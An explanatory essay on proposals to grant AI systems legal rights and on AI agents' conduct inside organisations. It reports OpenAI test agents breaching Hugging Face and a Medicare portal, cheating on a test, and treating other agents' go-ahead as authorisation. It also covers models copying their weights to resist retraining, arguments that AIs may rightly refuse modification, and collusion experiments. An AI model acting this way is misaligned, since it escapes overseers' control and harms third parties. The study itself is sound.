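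In June, the VVD had already ruled out another coalition with Wilders, according to NL Times, and most other large parties had never stopped excluding him. Exclusion has a democratic drawback, because a large group of voters learn that their party can't govern however well it does. Its effect on a party's vote is harder to predict. Estimates for 11 anti-immigration parties suggest that being shunned helped the Flemish Bloc in Belgium, would have hurt the Danish Progress Party and made little difference to most of the others.

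Exclusion also leaves fewer ways to form a majority. In February 2026 Rob Jetten of the social-liberal D66 took office at the head of a minority cabinet with the VVD and the Christian Democrats. The three parties held 66 seats (Dutch House of Representatives, *House and new cabinet debate government's statement of policy*), ten short of a majority. On the election results, they could reach a majority on the left with the Green–Labour alliance's 20 seats. On the right, JA21's nine seats would leave them one short, while the PVV's 26 would be enough.

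## Proposals to bring powerful AI systems into law, markets and government

In law, an AI system is software that somebody owns, so unlike a radical party that joins a coalition, it cannot own a building, sign an agreement or take an opponent to court. Some writers want to give the most capable systems their own legal status, arguing that this would make them less likely to turn on people. Others would keep AI as a tool and rely on the institutions that already supervise dangerous technologies.

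*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the most detailed case for legal status. It proposes letting artificial general intelligence (AGI) make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it, as corporations already can. Salib and Goldstein use AGI to mean systems at least as capable as people at most valuable work and able to carry out long plans. They assume that such a system would be at least partly misaligned and would anticipate how people might react to it. Their argument depends only on how the system behaves, so the system wouldn't have to be conscious.

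### Why both sides would attack under present law

A company that owns an AI system may copy, retrain or delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the company will want to replace even a partly misaligned system, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that can plan ahead will foresee this and have a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals, whatever they are, once the company deletes it or changes them. The police and courts would side with the company, which gives the system a reason to treat them as opponents too. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the system down, but much of the danger from its resistance falls on everybody else.

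Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a two-player game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AIs attack by doing whatever would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Each side would want its attack to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

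| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If the humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 2,000 in total, when peace would have given them 6,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that can lead two political factions to court an extremist whom both would rather refuse.

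The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on assumptions, above all that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Its difficulty is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but doesn't show that conflict is the likely outcome under present law.

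### Why duties or protection from shutdown would fail

The simplest remedy would be to impose legal duties on AI systems and punish those that break them. Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment can't deter a system that has no money to pay a fine and already expects its owner to delete it.

A government could instead forbid owners to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent, while still letting them make it work for them all day. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this protection raises what the AIs get when they submit to human demands from 0 to 1,500, and lowers what the humans get from 5,000 to 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, which would get them 3,000. The result is peace, but the humans are safe only while they exploit the AIs. If they left the AIs alone out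 of kindness, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

A small change in the numbers makes even this peace impossible. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, so the humans keep less than 2,999. They would rather leave the AIs alone and get 3,000, but then the AIs would attack.

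The AIs would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because any protection they receive requires the humans to give something up. If the AIs were growing stronger, the humans would be tempted to attack while they still could, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein's solution starts from ordinary commerce. Suppose a buyer and a seller have no court to enforce their deal. Each gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both will therefore cheat. An enforceable contract lowers the payoff for cheating an honest partner from 5 to 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

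Courts could enforce small contracts between humans and AIs, but not one large contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In a small contract, a company might give an AI computing time to use as it liked in return for designing a vaccine. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't get its work by threatening to destroy it.

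A good reputation might do the same job with less effort. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan points out that most customers never go to court, and that companies behave well largely because an angry customer can tell others. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that in a larger economy it relies on law in the background. Under present law, an owner who emptied an AI's digital wallet would be taking his own property.

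Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. A side can attack only once but can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade has become the better choice. Their appendix uses smaller numbers to show the same thing in three rounds. A lone attacker gets 10 and its victim nothing, and if both attack they get 2 each. Each round in which both honour their contract gives each side 4, so after three rounds each has 12.

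The appendix gets this result because an attacker ends with 10 in total no matter when it attacks. An AI that attacked in the third round would lose the 8 it had already earned from trade. If it kept the 8, it would end with 18 and would attack. Humans who expected this would want to attack in the second round, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein note elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. That solves the problem, but the argument then depends on how long both sides expect trade to last.

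They leave this out of their calculation and say in a footnote that discounting later gains would generally just require more rounds. That is too optimistic, because if there is some chance in every period that trade will end, the expected value of all future trade is limited, and adding rounds can't raise it above that limit.

In an illustration that is not from Salib and Goldstein, trade worth 500 a period that continues with probability 0.95 after each period has an expected total value of 500 ÷ 0.05, or 10,000.

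| Trade per period | Chance that it continues | Expected value of trade | Better choice against a peaceful opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 10,000 | Trade |
| 200 | 0.95 | 4,000 | Attack, for 5,000 |
| 500 | 0.85 | 3,333 | Attack, for 5,000 |

With Salib and Goldstein's figure of 3 per trade, the chance of trade continuing after each exchange would have to be above 0.9994. That allows for roughly a 20% chance that trade will end within a year if the two sides trade every day, but almost no chance if they trade once a year. An AI that expects to stop needing people soon has a reason to attack now, however good today's trade is.

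Peace isn't certain even when trade is very valuable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but is worth choosing only if the other side is likely enough to choose it too. If trade is worth 10,000, attacking is the better choice only when a side thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 83%. If trade is worth 5,100, that threshold falls to about 9%.

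Salib and Goldstein think law can help here by showing the AIs that humans intend to trade. Some scholars of international relations would object that powerful actors obey law only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges and police officers mostly follow the law, and that it changes too slowly for anyone to rewrite it during a crisis.

Supporters of these proposals also cite evidence from human conflicts. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These findings support the idea that trade can give people a stake in peace, but neither side in these conflicts could copy itself or expect to outperform the other at every kind of work, as powerful AI systems might.

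### Why the argument covers only AIs of moderate power

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three groups by power. People can reliably control a low-power system even if its goals conflict badly with theirs, so it gains nothing by attacking. Salib and Goldstein put GPT-4 in this group because its owner could turn it off. A high-power system could defeat humanity while losing little, and might need nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein say humans are "dead either way" if the first system considered for rights is this powerful.

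Rights can make a difference only for AI systems of moderate power. Such a system has some chance of escaping control, but it would risk a great deal in a war and could still gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein describe this range as roughly human-level ability, with wide margins on both sides.

They admit that it will be hard to tell when such a system is about to arrive, and they would rather grant rights too early than too late. They see little danger in giving a weak system some rights, because it would stay under control even with them. An early grant would also be a convincing signal, because humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force.

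The best objection they can think of is that granting AIs these rights early might be impossible to reverse, since AIs with contracts and property would soon be part of everyday life. They answer that people would want to revoke the rights only after AIs had done something very frightening, which would probably unite everybody behind revoking them.

This answer relies on people uniting and reversing course when both would be hardest. It also weakens the main argument, because an AI can't rely on rights that people can easily take away after a scare, and an innocent AI might lose all its rights because of what another one did. Paine found the same problem with dictators, whose rivals value an offer of office less when it is easy to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein need rights that are firm enough for AIs to trust but that humans can still cancel, and they don't show that any legal form would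 meet both requirements.

Their proposal would bring AIs into markets and courts, but it is more limited than the phrase "AI rights" suggests. They oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden jump in ability would upset the balance. They also oppose a right to reproduce, since a system that can copy itself could soon outnumber people. They reject a general right to privacy because it would hide how strong the AIs had become. They take no firm position on votes or political speech, and point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they have no political rights.

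### What happens as the AIs grow stronger

An AI with money could buy more computing power, political influence or weapons. It might cooperate while moderately powerful, then attack once it was too strong to resist. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but argue that rights would increase the risk only if the AI started with moderate power, used its rights to gain more, and gained enough to enter the high-power group. Otherwise, they say, rights either make no difference or delay a war that would have happened anyway.

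That conclusion depends on war being almost certain without rights. Suppose a moderately powerful AI would win half of all conflicts, and that giving it rights creates a 20% chance that it will grow too strong to resist and then attack. If conflict is certain without rights, granting them cuts the chance of a human defeat from 50% to 20%. But if the chance of conflict without rights is only 30%, the chance of defeat is 15%, and granting rights raises it to 20%. The choice of a prisoner's dilemma as the model makes rights appear to have so little downside.

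Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. They suggest forbidding AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to keep records of how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI become ungovernable, because an AI that is gathering power may not have harmed anyone yet. Giving AIs property and contract rights could make punishment work, because they would then have something to lose.

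But regulators would have to discover the breach first, and some of their evidence would come from records the AI itself kept. The information assumption is that they could discover it, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than the people checking it.

Another approach would be to make sure the AIs would have a lot to lose from war. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable shutdown system would help, as would a device that wrecked the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

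Peace could also become worse for humans in the example. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from a war and would accept nothing less in a deal. Humans could expect only 8% from fighting, so they might have to settle for a share anywhere from 8% to 28%. Peace would still be possible, but it would do little to protect what people owned.

### Would people still have anything to sell?

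Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer the AIs. At first that could be land, machines or computer chips, but an AI needs to buy these only once. For trade to continue, human work has to stay valuable.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks, especially handling awkward physical objects, for longer than many forecasters think, though not forever. Their main argument is about comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. A slower accountant will do it for $300, so she hires the accountant.

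An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might likewise pay people to look after its servers, because chips used to control repair robots couldn't spend that time on primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so hiring them would leave the AI more chip time for its search. Salib and Goldstein accept that this argument fails if energy, rather than chip time, is the scarce resource. People need energy too, and an AI short of it might do better to seize the power supply and let them "starve in the dark".

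Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people a living income or peace with AIs. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who favours legal freedom for AIs, argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that people could keep a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Trade can prevent war only if it is worth more to the AI than everything it could take by force. Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI generally gains more from each bargain, because its time is more valuable. But a more capable AI would also win a war with fewer losses and make better use of whatever it seized. If its gains from attacking grow faster than its gains from trade, peace becomes less stable as the AI becomes more capable.

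### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier and simpler case in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. He asked his students what kind of future robots they would want, and most preferred weak ones that people could easily dominate. Hanson preferred capable, law-abiding robots, which would make better trading partners. He argued that people needn't care much what robots wanted if the robots got it through voluntary exchange.

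Hanson also considered a later period in which robots are far more capable than people. He compared people in that period to a retiree choosing a country to live in. The retiree has little work to offer and doesn't need to share the locals' values, as long as the locals respect his savings. Hanson thought people could do well if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves.

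His argument therefore covers the high-power systems that Salib and Goldstein leave out. Even if the AIs no longer needed human work, they would depend on a legal system that also protected human property. The argument's weak point is that they might be able to exclude people from that system without damaging it for themselves. Human governments have often protected the property of some groups while taking that of others, and Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese inquisitors who targeted rich Jewish merchants. A shared legal system would protect people best if AIs found it hard to tell human property from their own, for example because people and AIs owned shares in the same companies.

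Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) is closer to Salib and Goldstein. He argues that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's has few lawful options. If it reveals its goals, the owner may retrain it, so it has reason to hide them or try to escape. If it could sell its labour and keep the proceeds, it could pursue its goals openly. Drescher cites Barnett's essay in *Beyond Control* (2025), a short defence of AI rights, and likewise argues that an AI that does not fear modification has much less reason to deceive people.

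This could give the host better information, which is an advantage over a system of threats. But an honest AI and a deceptive one would both ask for freedom, and granting it wouldn't reveal which one was deceptive. Barnett's proposal also gives up more control than most absorption does. An owner who can no longer retrain or delete a system has lost the usual means of correcting a mistake and has to rely on courts and the AI's interest in continued trade.

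### Keeping AI as a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and reject the idea that it is a rival with which people must make peace. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They expect particularly slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Companies would learn how reliable a system was in less important jobs before trusting it with more important ones.

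They would control AI with methods from other industries and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and mechanisms that stop a system when something goes wrong. They don't want safety to depend mainly on the model having good values, since a harmless-looking request can be part of a harmful plan that the model can't detect. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

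This is absorption without legal rights, and it relies on information, dependence and reversal. It has the advantage of using existing institutions, and people can apply it one workplace at a time. But a company under pressure from competitors may give its systems wide permissions before it knows how they behave. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that unreliable systems are bad for business and that regulators can add to the incentive for caution.

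Their disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is mostly about facts. Companies and regulators don't need to offer AI systems rights in exchange for cooperation if they can keep those systems in the low-power group. If they can't, audits and permissions may fail against a system that understands them and tries to evade them. How AI agents already behave in organisations is better evidence on this than a game-theoretic model or an analogy with electricity.

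### The social contract

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya goes further than any of these writers in rejecting control. She argues that current safety methods amount to telling an AI to share its designers' values or be destroyed. This threat works only if the AI values its own survival and the designers can keep a permanent advantage over it in knowledge and physical power. She thinks existing models already value their own survival to some degree. Her evidence includes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model tried to copy its weights to another location in 35–80% of trials in one setting, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about new training.

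She argues that the second condition will fail because people can't reliably detect deception in a complex system or indefinitely outmanoeuvre one that is faster and more intelligent than they are. Retraining a deceptive system may only teach it to hide its deception better. She expects the present approach to end in a takeover by AIs that pretended to share human values.

Sekatskaya wants AIs to keep humane values voluntarily. She compares this to a person who cares about babies and would refuse an imaginary pill that ended that concern, even for a reward. A superintelligent AI that could rewrite itself might likewise refuse to delete its concern for people, provided it saw that concern as its own. She thinks this can happen only if people recognise the AI as an agent, with the right to change itself and not to be altered without its consent. On that basis, people and AIs would agree to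 a "Synthetic Social Contract", a framework for mutually beneficial cooperation.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to self-improvement, because they think it would make peace less stable. They are closer to Sekatskaya on protection from interference. They argue that such protection can't secure peace by itself, but their proposal would let AIs sue people who intentionally harmed them. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep their own goals and cooperate because they benefit from it, while Sekatskaya's proposal depends on AIs caring about people, at least if AIs become much stronger than humans.

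Her case against control also creates a problem for her contract. If people can't control a faster and more intelligent agent, they can't make it keep an agreement either, so the contract would hold only if the AI still gained from it or already cared about people. She may well be right that coercion makes genuine concern less likely, but removing coercion doesn't create that concern. In the experiment she cites, the model was protecting values it had acquired in earlier training, which suggests that training can instil lasting values as well as provoke resistance.

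The proposals differ most clearly in the control assumptions they use.

| Proposal | Needs | Rejects or does without |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | Dependence and better conduct through trade, information to enforce duties, reversal in an emergency | Any change in the AIs' aims |
| Hanson | AIs' dependence on a law they share with people | Outnumbering, reversal, any change in aims |
| Barnett | Better conduct because AIs have lawful ways to pursue their goals | Reversal by an owner, any change in aims |
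| Narayanan and Kapoor | Information, dependence, reversal | Moderation of any kind |
| Sekatskaya | AIs that freely keep values they share with people | Permanent dependence, information and reversal |

### Confiscation, extortion and divided hosts

One of Drescher's readers asked why an AI should trust property rights more than protection from shutdown. The reader argued that if AIs became very rich, human lawmakers would have a huge incentive to confiscate that wealth. Drescher replied that after enough rounds of trade, confiscation would be self-defeating because humans would lose the gains from further trade. She added that blockchain technology can make property hard to confiscate.

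The model can't be used to settle this, because it fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000 however rich the victim has become. In the earlier illustration, each side gains 500 a period and future trade is worth 10,000. An AI that saved everything would have 10,000 after 20 periods, and from then on humans could gain more by taking its savings than by continuing to trade. The AI could protect itself by spending what it earned, or by keeping its wealth where no government could reach it. But if it hid its wealth, governments couldn't collect the fines that are supposed to make it obey the law. People would likewise have reason to worry about AIs that had become strong enough to take their savings.

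Another objection is that granting rights to a dangerous system rewards it for being dangerous. Drescher considers the comparison with theft, since nobody would give a thief legal title to goods just because he could steal them. She answers that governments are much stronger than thieves and would have to bargain with them if they weren't. She also argues that an AI's preferences may matter morally, which would make its claim different from a thief's. The first answer is consistent with Salib and Goldstein's model, but it means an AI might gain by looking more dangerous than it is. McMahon and Slantchev's general had a similar reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength.

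Not building such systems would avoid these problems. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on building them until researchers know how to make them safe might be wise if it were feasible, but they see serious political and practical barriers. Sekatskaya also accepts that the only absolute guarantee of safety is never to build superintelligence. Both proposals therefore treat absorption into institutions as the best course if such systems are built anyway. Governments could still try to delay such systems while preparing a legal status for them, although a promise of rights might encourage companies to build them sooner.

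The hardest practical problem may be getting humans to act together. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and rely on national law to coordinate companies, courts and police. But a company that had spent billions training a system would have good reason to oppose a law letting the system keep its earnings. Nor does any court have authority over rival governments. One country could let AIs own property but restrict their growth, while another continued to treat them as property or offered them computing power with no restrictions. An AI that could deal with both would have less reason to accept the first country's duties, much as Hitler could wait while Papen and Schleicher competed for his support.

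## AI agents at work inside organisations: experiments and incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI systems with audits, monitoring and limited permissions, while Salib and Goldstein doubt that such controls will hold against more capable systems. Researchers have begun to study the problem in simulations, where AI agents run invented firms or government offices under different rules. Outside the simulations, AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, and in 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of other organisations.

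### Two firms and an automatic regulator

In the Cournot model of competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms that sell the same two goods can both earn more if each leaves one good to the other. This form of collusion is called market division, and firms can arrive at it without discussing it.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of two such firms. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model running both firms and three with different models. The agents could not talk to each other, but each saw up to 30 past rounds of output, prices and profits and kept notes on its strategy.

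The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. Under the first, agents simply tried to make money. Under the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion, with no penalty for ignoring it. Under the third, a computer program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended a firm from trading. A firm could also earn back its good standing. The program never changed an agent's decision about how much to produce.

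| Rules | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 24.4% | 5.6% | $66,815 |

The written ban had little effect on collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, which shows that the agents responded to penalties but not that they accepted the rule. The program had to intervene often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and acting against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

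Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit a firm makes from colluding in each round, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected size of that penalty. If collusion is worth an extra $300 and the regulator catches it 60% of the time, a penalty of $500 is enough. If the agents learn to hide it and the chance of a penalty falls to 20%, the penalty has to be $1,500.

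Detection was unusually easy in this market because every price and quantity was public. The program also fined firms for concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. An agent that kept prices high in another way could have avoided some of the fines and appeared not to collude in the results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming. Profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, which suggests that the agents did compete more, although the fines probably explain part of the fall.

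### Simulated government offices

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents act as public institutions, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, each with its own objectives, powers and limits. The researchers compared three arrangements, labelled communist, socialist and federal, that differed in how far they concentrated executive power and in who oversaw it. The labels don't describe real countries. A separate AI model read the transcripts and scored any corruption. Its scores agreed substantially with those of human readers on a sample of 200 passages.

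The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one passage of severe corruption, such as a serious abuse of authority.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 50 | 100 |

The "socialist" arrangement, which spread authority and relied on collective oversight, had the lowest rate for four of the six models. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that an institution's structure matters more than the choice of model, except when a model fails under every arrangement. Their figures only weakly support the claim that structure matters more. Moving GPT-5 Mini from the "communist" to the "socialist" arrangement cut severe corruption from 50% to 10%, but replacing it with Claude under the "communist"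 arrangement had the same effect.

They also suggest, because Qwen3.5-4B failed in every run, that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure. But Qwen3.5-4B may instead have been too weak to follow the rules. The larger Qwen3.5-9B did better in two of the three arrangements, and Claude, which is far more capable than any of these small Qwen models, did best overall.

The percentages imply only about ten runs for each combination. A model with a true failure rate of 20% would have no failures in ten runs about one time in nine, so Claude's score of zero is weak evidence that its failure rate is low. Removing the political labels gave similar results, but the researchers tried this only with GPT-5 Mini.

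### Does a staged test predict conduct at work?

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) criticises economic simulations, including the Cournot experiment, for relying on heavily restricted set-ups, often with two agents and a fixed way of interacting. Vedanta and Kumaraguru likewise warn that their stylised offices are not working institutions. An agent in a real company has more ways to break a rule and more people who might notice. An agent in an experiment may also recognise that it is being tested, and either treat a simulated bribe as part of a game or behave unusually well, so it isn't obvious whether the experiments overstate or understate misconduct.

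After the July incident described below, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the same test used the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. This is OpenAI's own measurement of one kind of misconduct, but it means that a company can't assume a failure rate from one setting holds in another.

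A model that misbehaves much less often in ordinary work than in tests can still cause many incidents. If it misbehaved in 5% of test tasks and 0.05% of ordinary ones, a company giving it a million ordinary tasks a day would have 500 incidents daily.

The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for forecasting how often agents will break them. The finding that agents ignored a written ban but responded to fines might well hold in other settings where somebody can see the offence, though there is no reason to expect the 5.6% figure to hold.

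### Agents in AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

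Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. When Claude led the work, a person still set the task and oversaw it.

Anthropic drew the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the ratings were equally inflated in both months, the index could overstate the level, but that would be unlikely to explain a rise this steep. The main point, that Anthropic now relies on agents for much of its research, does not depend on outside bodies accepting the 26% figure.

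The company also described how it supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, this comes to over 21,000 blocked, or nearly 700 a day. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated checks and passed about 50 cases to people.

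Business Today says one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. If each case is a single transcript, a person examines roughly one in every one to two million. Supervision at this scale depends almost entirely on software, and the number of blocked decisions does not show how many bad ones got through. People were already struggling to keep up with the agents' ordinary output. In June, Anthropic said human review of code had become the bottleneck in its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

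### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. To measure what the models could do, it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. It relied on isolation for safety, so the agents worked on separate virtual computers without open internet access, and most were not supposed to communicate with one another.

The agents got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also reached parts of OpenAI's research systems. A later Fortune report, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

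OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. Some drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. A supervisor watching only for an AI with grand ambitions would have missed the start of this behaviour.

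The agents also accepted permission from one another. One paused after recognising that its instructions didn't cover an attack on a real company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to join. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how it would act in a group like this.

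OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' summary of the company's technical report (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who responded to a related system failure in early July didn't know how significant those messages were. They repaired the faults they had found and allowed the tests to resume.

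Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first unauthorised message. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

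OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not turned them on for these tests, so even reliable monitors would not have helped in July. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim may overstate how well the monitors would detect something unfamiliar.

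Most of what the public knows about the failure of supervision comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after the warnings in May and the decisions of 5 July, and ends before OpenAI discovered the attack. It covers what the agents did to Hugging Face much better than why OpenAI's staff took so long to notice.

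### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Its task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

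OpenAI discovered this only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review old tests and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the chronology, and documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November establish much of it. The table compares the two incidents, using Australian dates for the Medicare breach.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
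|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Longest possible delay before it was told | 10 days | 83 days |
| Had the organisation already noticed? | Yes | No |

OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the Medicare breach before telling anyone in Australia. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government was also slow, as the news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

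OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the issue as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. A company acting in good faith could easily have these reasons for delay. That makes them more worrying, because a warning can arrive months late even when the host isn't hiding anything.

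OpenAI found the breach weeks after the agent had finished its task, too late to stop the agent. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Nobody can therefore use the known incidents to calculate how often agents exceed their permissions, because the count depends on how hard developers look and what they disclose.

OpenAI did investigate much more thoroughly afterwards, and was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. By October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about incidents. Anthropic, whose agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, told the inquiry that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving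 Australian government sites.

Reporting may now be improving. Kwon said that real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. This is one case, from a time when the company was under intense scrutiny. In October the Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and by December it planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

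### What the developers could stop, and what it cost

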